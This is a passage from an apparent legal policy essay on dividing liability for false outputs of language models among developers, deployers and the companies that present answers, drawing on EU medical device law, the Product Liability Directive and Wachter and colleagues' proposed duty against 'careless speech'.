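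Suppose the lender pays the developer €0.05 for each note, or €500 for 10,000. In the earlier example, 400 of those notes contain errors that cost the lender itself €50 each, or €20,000 in total. Even if the lender could show that the developer broke the contract, it could recover at most €500, or 2.5% of its loss. It would probably recover less, because such terms usually exclude indirect losses.

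Developers will take on some risk from outputs when customers insist. OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to defend business customers, subject to conditions, against claims that an output infringed someone's copyright. There is a reasonable explanation for treating false outputs differently. The developer chose the training data, and an infringing passage infringes in most uses, whereas the harm from a false sentence depends heavily on what the customer does with it. That explains why a developer would refuse to cover all losses from false outputs, but the developer could still promise a maximum error rate on a defined task and refund part of the price if the model did worse.

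The woman with the electricity bills never signed these contracts, so they do not bind her. If she has a claim, she can bring it against the lender, the developer or both. In practice she will usually bring it against the lender, as Moffatt did against the airline, and under these terms the lender could pass almost none of the cost on to the developer.

### A question about ibuprofen

Millions of people use a general chatbot with no other company between them and the developer. Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks one whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee and is told yes, though the combination can cause serious bleeding. No clinic chose this chatbot, tested it on patients like him or told its staff to check the answers. The AI Act does not count people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers, so he has no duties under it. If anyone is to carry the duty of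 accuracy, it has to be the company that runs the chatbot, usually the model's developer.

The company that runs the chatbot has most of a deployer's advantages. It writes the chatbot's instructions, and it can add filters and source checks and study what people ask. But it seldom learns what happened afterwards, so it may be unable to tell from its records whether a man who stopped asking questions was satisfied or ended up in hospital.

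The developer can also run much larger tests than a deployer can. To show that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, someone would have to check about 30,000 representative answers and find no dangerous ones. Few clinics could do that. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If one in 10,000 of them received a dangerous answer, that would be more than 23,000 people every week. Some of the tests would have to involve real users, because people using the models in Bean and colleagues' experiment did far worse than the models did alone.

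### Medical devices and what their makers intend

Whether the law requires such tests depends largely on medical device law. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. That intention appears in the manufacturer's labels, instructions, advertising and other statements. Under one of the regulation's recitals, general-purpose software is not a device, even if people use it in healthcare.

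Software that gives information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before sale. An AI system in that class is also high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 15 applies to it. An app advertised as a drug interaction checker would probably have to meet all these requirements, while a general chatbot that gives the same answer about ibuprofen may not have to meet any of them.

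The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar gap in *Brain Products*, a 2012 case about a system that recorded electrical signals from the brain. A competitor argued that the system needed certification as a medical device. BioSemi, the system's maker, replied that it did not sell the system for medical use. The Court held that equipment of this kind is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, even if it could be used for one.

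American law also starts from intended use, but it allows more kinds of evidence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule refers to the seller's "objective intent", which the agency can infer from advertising, the product's design or the circumstances of its sale. One of the rule's examples is a seller who knows that people use the product for a purpose the seller neither states nor advertises. Since 2021 the rule has protected sellers of lawfully marketed devices when the only evidence of a new intended use is their knowledge that health professionals use the device that way. That protection does not obviously extend to a chatbot that was never authorised as a device and whose users are patients.

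In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if it advises health professionals who can review the reasons for its recommendation. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients, such as the man with the sore knee. As the law is written, software intended to tell patients which drugs they can combine may well be a medical device in the United States too.

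Developers describe their health features with this law in mind. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it called the model its best yet for health questions and said ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional. Three months earlier, it had published HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations built with 262 doctors. In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space where users can connect their medical records, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI did not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK at launch. Anthropic let some subscribers connect health records to Claude the same month, and said Claude would acknowledge uncertainty and refer people to professionals.

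OpenAI's usage policies fit poorly with these features. Since October 2025 they have prohibited people from using its services to provide tailored medical advice without a licensed professional. But a person who uploads her blood results and asks what they mean for her will probably receive what she regards as tailored advice.

Regulators have mostly left general chatbots alone. In June 2025 the EU's device authorities revised their guidance on software and kept the manufacturer's intended purpose as the starting point. In November 2025 the FDA asked outside advisers about mental health devices that use generative AI, none of which it had yet authorised. In January 2026 it relaxed its guidance on wellness products and on software for clinicians. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said in a television interview that software that simply provides information does not need FDA regulation. That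 is agency policy, and a later commissioner could read the same rule on intended use more strictly.

### Should known use count as intended use?

The case for counting health use is that a company can hardly call it unforeseen when it reports 230 million weekly health users, builds a medical test with hundreds of doctors and advertises the results. If the company's written statement of purpose still decides the matter, the company with the most patients has the lightest duties. For example, a German company had to produce evidence of safety and performance to get EU certification in 2025 for Prof. Valmed, a tool based on a language model that answers doctors' medical questions, even though its users are trained to spot mistakes. Gilbert, Harvey and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that chatbots that give medical advice to patients need approval as medical devices.

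The counterargument is that knowledge is a poor test of intention. People have looked up their symptoms in search engines for decades, and search companies know it, but nobody certifies a search engine as a medical device. A rule based on knowledge would also penalise developers that study how people use their products, because a company that published a count of its users' health questions would have to seek approval, while one that never counted them could say it did not know.

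Approval also suits a general chatbot poorly, because assessors examine a particular version for a stated use and developers now replace some models within weeks. A company facing this burden might make its chatbot refuse every medical question. That would stop it from telling the man that ibuprofen is safe, but also from telling someone else that her sudden headache needs an ambulance.

The objection about search engines is weaker than it looks, because a search engine traditionally sent people to pages that others had written, while a chatbot composes an answer to one person's question. The objection about knowledge is stronger, but regulators can meet it by judging what a company does instead of what it knows. A developer chooses to connect medical records and advertise its scores on health tests. On that basis, ChatGPT Health is a much better candidate for device status than an ordinary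 chatbot, regardless of its disclaimer. The drawback is that the man could type the same question into the ordinary chat window and get the same wrong answer.

Liability law may help him more than device law. A new EU directive on product liability covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective, and an injured person does not have to prove fault. The developer could still point to *Krone*, a 2021 case about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The developer would say that its chatbot's answer is the same kind of advice, and the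 man would reply that the chatbot is itself the product and generated the answer.

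## How should the duty be divided?

The man who asked about ibuprofen has only one company to blame, because the developer of the model also runs the chatbot. The woman who lost her loan over the false sentence about her electricity bills could blame the lender, the company that built the lender's system, or the developer of the model inside it. Lawmakers could put a duty of accuracy on any one of these companies or divide it among them.

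### Four tests for placing a duty

The duty could fall on the company that knows how the model will be used. In the woman's case that is the lender, which knows before it requests a note that someone's loan will depend on it.

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a different test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. For AI errors, the answer depends on the error. Suppose a developer could spend €10 million on training its model to admit uncertainty, and 10,000 deployers could prevent the same errors with checks that cost €5,000 each. The checks would cost €50 million in total, so the developer should do the work. But if the model misreads one lender's badly scanned payslips, that lender can buy a better scanner for €1,000. (All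 these figures are invented.)

Injured people also need someone who can pay. A credit union that wrongly rejected thousands of applicants might be unable to compensate them, while a large developer could probably pay or buy insurance. But if the developer always paid, the credit union would have less reason to replace its scanner.

The last test is whose behaviour the duty would change. In the earlier example, the applicant suffers most of the harm from a wrong note. If the lender had to compensate her, it could no longer afford its current error rate and would have to improve its system or stop using it. A badly designed duty can encourage work that does not improve accuracy. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter complained that current incentives lead developers to reduce their liability instead of making their models more truthful.

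### A duty on deployers and users

Generative AI developers defended this position in their replies to the ICO, arguing that only deployers and users choose the purpose. Some trades already work this way. An advertiser must describe its products accurately whether a person or a language model wrote the text, so it has to check the model's draft before publishing. A lender with the same duty would have to check its credit notes or choose a better system.

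However, a deployer cannot repair the model, may not be able to afford to test it, and under the usual contracts cannot recover much of its loss from the developer. Supporters can reply that deployers are free to reject a poorly documented model, which would force developers to compete on accuracy. A large bank can realistically do this, but a credit union has to accept the standard terms. Nor would this freedom help the man with the sore knee. He chose the purpose of his question, so on this view he is responsible for checking the answer that injured him.

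### A general duty on developers

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue in detail for a duty that applies whatever the use. They start from the premise that developers pursue truthfulness alongside helpfulness, efficiency and profit. They call language models "incidental truth tellers" because a model's true statements come from what was common in its training text or what human raters preferred.

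They call the resulting falsehoods and half-truths "careless speech", and define it by two conditions. The text must answer a factual prompt in a way that an average user would reasonably take as true. It must also have at least one of these faults:

- a factual error or invention
- reliance on a single viewpoint
- missing context
- no sign of uncertainty
- no references
- references that do not match the cited text
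- an inaccurate summary of a source

A prompt can implicitly call for facts. Someone who asks for the best way to cook a steak wants an opinion, but expects it to involve real cooking techniques.

This definition avoids much of the difficulty about unknown uses, because the system always receives the prompt even if the developer never learns what the answer is for. A question about a real woman's payment record is a factual prompt, but the studio's request for a plot is not. The prompt is still incomplete evidence, because a request to summarise a complaint looks the same whether the complaint is real or a prop in a game.

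Wachter and colleagues are more concerned with small errors that accumulate than with spectacular fabrications. For example, an American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote much of the Scots-language Wikipedia. He looked up words one by one in a dictionary and kept the English sentence structure, which made Scots look like English in a funny accent. Few people read the pages, so the errors lasted. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it made the same kind of mistake. They fear that language models will fill reference works with plausible errors, and that developers will then train the next models on those works.

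In "Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?", Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell found only limited duties to tell the truth in EU law, in fields such as science, education, archives and advertising. Extending such a duty to a specialised product is fairly simple, since a chatbot that assesses patients does much the same job as a medical practitioner. For a general-purpose model, they suggest adding the duties together, so that the developer of a model that can work in many fields requiring truthfulness might owe a general duty.

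This is the weakest step in their argument, because the existing duties do not form a single standard. An advertiser must not mislead buyers, while a state must ensure that teaching is objective, critical and pluralistic. Someone would still have to decide which duty applied to a given answer. The researchers do not rely on this step alone, and they conclude that lawmakers should create a new duty.

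The best precedent the researchers found is a 2013 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Google's autocomplete had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" to people who typed a businessman's name. The court knew that the suggestions reflected other people's searches, but held that users expect them to have some real connection to the name. Google did not have to screen suggestions in advance, but once someone reported an infringement, it had to prevent similar ones in future. The researchers compare this to fine-tuning a language model to correct known errors. They acknowledge that the businessman won because the suggestions damaged his reputation, so the case might not help with a subtle error about history.

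Under their proposal, developers of general-purpose models and companies that sell products built on them would have to minimise careless speech. They would have to align their models with reliable sources, draw on a representative range of views, and report to public institutions and civil society on how they did so. On contentious topics, they would also have to involve the public. They would not have to guarantee the truth, which no developer could do.

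The first obstacle to a duty of truth is free expression. Wachter and colleagues accept that Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects incorrect statements as well as correct ones, so a developer could argue that the duty lets the state supervise speech. They treat the duty instead as a limit on how a company does business, which EU law allows in the public interest. The EU's Court of Justice has, for example, upheld restrictions on marketing wine as "easily digestible".

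That answer is convincing for claims about birthdays and drug interactions, but less so for claims about a disputed election, because a government that receives reports on how a chatbot discusses the election may try to influence its answers. This objection is even stronger in the United States, where the Constitution protects much false speech. Bhardwaj (2026) nevertheless argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that American courts should hold the companies responsible.

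The other obstacle is disagreement about what is true. Li and colleagues point out that philosophers have competing theories of truth. A regulator that measured answers against a chosen set of data might therefore be enforcing one group's view. Wachter and colleagues respond that nobody, public or private, should be the "sole arbiter of truth". The duty they propose covers how a developer checks and justifies claims, without prescribing an official answer. This reduces the danger of an official truth but makes the duty harder to enforce, because a regulator would have to decide how many viewpoints are enough. A range of viewpoints would also not help with the woman's electricity bills, since the only good source is the utility's payment record.

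The proposal would not get the rejected loan applicant compensation either. Wachter and colleagues set aside individual losses, such as lost money, because they think existing laws already deal with them, but those laws have large gaps for someone in her position. Their proposed duty would do most to change developers' incentives, and it would give the work of reducing common errors to the developers, who can probably do it most cheaply.

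### A duty on whoever presents the answer

The Munich and Aachen courts came close to this position when they held Google responsible for false AI answers about a publisher and a doctor. The case for it is that readers treat an answer as a statement by the company that shows it to them, and that company can check or remove the answer. Nobody has to work out why the reader asked, and the injured person knows whom to sue.

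But the company that shows the answer may not have made the model. Wachter and colleagues raise this problem for online platforms, which often cannot retrain the models they use and so have limited power to prevent further falsehoods. A court could reply that a company can block a statement, switch off a feature or change supplier without retraining anything. These measures can deal with a falsehood that someone has already reported, but they do not prevent the next one.

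A larger gap is that a rule about public answers does not cover private uses, such as the lender's credit notes and the utility's summaries. Yet a false statement in a private file can do more harm than one on a website, where the woman might find it.

### A duty divided along the supply chain

Under this proposal, developers measure and disclose how accurate their models are, downstream developers test their systems for a particular use, and deployers monitor the results. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) defends a similar division of the Act's duties, based on four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability.

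If the duty is divided by control, a company's responsibility should grow with its influence over the system. The developer controls the model's architecture, training data and built-in safeguards, while the deployer controls who uses the system, for which tasks, and with what human checks. Dividing the duty by foreseeability also makes both companies responsible, because a developer can predict general faults, such as a tendency to produce disinformation, without knowing every use. Teichmann concludes that developers should have duties of transparency and safety, and that companies closer to the use should manage its risks. A firm that trains an existing model further would document only its own changes and rely on the original documentation for the rest.

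This division does well on knowledge and cost, but the woman can still lose her loan even if every company does its part. Suppose the developer honestly discloses its error rates, the maker of the credit tool shows that fewer than 0.1% of notes are wrong, and the lender checks 300 notes a month. Up to ten notes in every 10,000 could still be wrong. If hers is one of them, she has no claim against anyone for breach of duty. If one company did breach its duty, she would have to find out which.

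Lawmakers can separate the duty to prevent errors from the duty to pay for them. Each company involved would have its own task in preventing errors, but a person harmed by one could claim the whole loss from any of the companies, which would then divide the cost among themselves. EU product liability law already works this way when a defective component makes a product unsafe.

### A duty for every use the developer has not ruled out

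The European Commission's draft guidelines take this approach to AI systems that companies sell as suitable for almost anything. The argument for it is that a developer that leaves its system's uses open to attract more customers should also accept the duties those customers bring.

A developer's lawyers could defeat the rule with one paragraph excluding every sensitive use. Supporters would therefore insist that an exclusion be credible. If a developer prohibited credit assessment but received 50,000 requests a month containing loan applications, it would have to block those requests or lose the benefit of the exclusion.

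To stop developers from not looking at the requests, a court could consider what a reasonable developer would have noticed as well as what this one did. Even then, the rule improves accuracy only if the developer keeps allowing the use and pays for the testing.

### Liability for defective software

Some injured people will soon have another route to compensation under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, no. 2024/2853), which replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Software counts as a product whether customers install it or use it online, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

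A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider both how the manufacturer presents the product and the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which includes use that results from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Asking a chatbot about ibuprofen is surely a foreseeable use. Warnings cannot by themselves make a defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. The disclaimers and liability caps in developers' terms would therefore protect them much less under these rules.

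The test is safety, however, and most inaccuracy is not dangerous. The Directive also covers only certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes

Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not count by themselves. The man with internal bleeding could claim, but the woman could not claim for her lost loan. Nor could she argue that the false sentence corrupted the data in the utility's file, because the utility uses that file professionally. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but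 not if it loses their money.

The man would still face the argument from *Krone*, the case about the horseradish column, because the Directive does not treat information, such as the content of e-books, as a product. But a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. The man has the better argument because the chatbot composed its answer to him by running software, whereas an e-book contains the same words for every reader. However, no court has yet applied the Directive to a chatbot.

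He would have to prove his injury, the defect and the link between them. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. He does not have to explain how the model works.

If he had used a health app built on another company's model, he could claim against the app's maker and, if the model itself was defective, against the model's developer. Each would then be liable for the full amount. A small software company may agree with the maker of the final product that the maker will not recover the compensation from it, but this does not reduce what the injured person can claim.

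### How far the new liability rules have got

According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a correction changed the Directive's scope from products marketed after 9 December 2026 to those marketed after 8 December, so a chatbot launched on 9 December is covered. Older products stay under the old rules, but a product substantially modified by a software update counts as new. Developers replace their models so often that the old rules may not apply to a popular chatbot for long.

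A directive normally binds companies in a country only once that country has written it into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven at an early stage. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany was among the most advanced of the twelve. Nicolas (2026) wrote in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* on 1 December that the new law would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Austria was further behind. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that a public consultation on Austria's draft had ended on 12 November, but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person may have to rely on the old national law, which courts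 must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can, or seek compensation from the state.

A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in other cases, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. The directive might not have helped the woman. Wachter and colleagues interpret the draft as covering only fully automated systems, and a loan officer read the note about her before rejecting her application.

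Some politicians want to try again. In October, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal had left and the case for new rules in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Later that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parties that usually support the Commission's president were divided over new rules.

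### Who would answer for each error

The table shows each approach applied alone, without the GDPR or defamation law. For the studio, we assume that the finished game repeats the false sentence about a recognisable woman.

| Who has the duty | Game studio | Utility | Lender | Man asking a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers and users | Studio | Utility | Lender | **No one** but himself |
| Developers, whatever the use | **No one**, because the studio asked for fiction | Developer, if it did too little to prevent such errors | Developer, if it did too little | Developer, if it did too little |
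| Whoever presents the answer to the public | Studio | **No one** | **No one** | Company that runs the chatbot |
| Each company in the supply chain | Whichever failed in its task | Whichever failed in its task | Whichever failed in its task | Developer, which has all the tasks |
| Developers, for every use they have not ruled out | Developer, or **no one** if it ruled the use out | Developer, or **no one** if it ruled the use out | Developer, or **no one** if it ruled the use out | Developer, or **no one** if it ruled out medical advice |
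| Manufacturers, under the Product Liability Directive | **No one**, for harm to reputation | **No one**, for a false entry | **No one**, for a lost loan | Developer, if the answer counts as part of a defective product |

Each row of the table has gaps, but some rows fill gaps in others. Combining a duty on deployers with a duty on whoever presents answers to the public would give every injured person in the table someone to hold responsible. This combination would not require anyone to improve the underlying model, although deployers might demand improvements. A provider can also exclude a use without leaving a gap. The AI Act, for example, makes a lender responsible if it uses a chatbot for a purpose the provider has excluded.

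The table does not show another kind of gap. A duty to minimise errors or to perform a task ends when the company has done enough, so no one is responsible for the errors that remain. Liability without fault would cover those errors too, but the EU has limited it mainly to physical and psychological injury and damage to property or private data.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, cannot see what people do with the copies, correct them or withdraw them.

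A duty on deployers is easy to apply to models whose uses the developer cannot foresee, because it does not depend on what the developer knows. A lender that downloads a model becomes responsible for the accuracy of its own notes. A duty on whoever presents the answer would also exempt the developer, unless the developer ran its own chatbot.

A general duty on developers would apply mainly before release, when they could choose better sources and train the model to express uncertainty. If someone reported a falsehood after release, developers could correct only the next version, and people could go on using the old one for years. Users could also train the model further and undo the developers' work.

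The divided duty suits open-weight models better, since a developer can measure and disclose errors before it gives up control. Teichmann explains the AI Act's lighter treatment of open models by arguing that some duties become impractical once a model is in other people's hands. That justifies excusing the developer from monitoring but not from documentation, which takes no more work to write for an open model. A lender that downloads a model may need the documentation more, because it may have no contract with the developer and nobody to ask.

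Treating every use as intended unless the developer rules it out creates a dilemma, because the developer can prohibit a use such as credit assessment in its licence but cannot check whether anyone obeys. If the prohibition is enough to exclude the use, every developer will add one. If the developer must also enforce the prohibition, it can never exclude a use, and it would have to either make a free model accurate enough for banks, courts and hospitals or stop publishing it.

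The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a model released this way into a product it sells, the company is liable for the model's defects and the original developer is not. The exemption would protect a university that publishes a model for research. It may not protect a company that gives its model away to attract customers to its paid services, because the Directive also covers products that businesses supply free of charge.

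The licence matters too, because the Directive describes open-source licences as ones that let anyone run, copy, study and change the software freely. Meta's Llama 2 came with a policy that prohibited certain uses, such as intentionally deceiving people. A rule that treats every use as intended unless the developer excludes it would give a company reason to prohibit as many uses as possible, but each prohibition could weaken its claim under the Directive that the model is open source.
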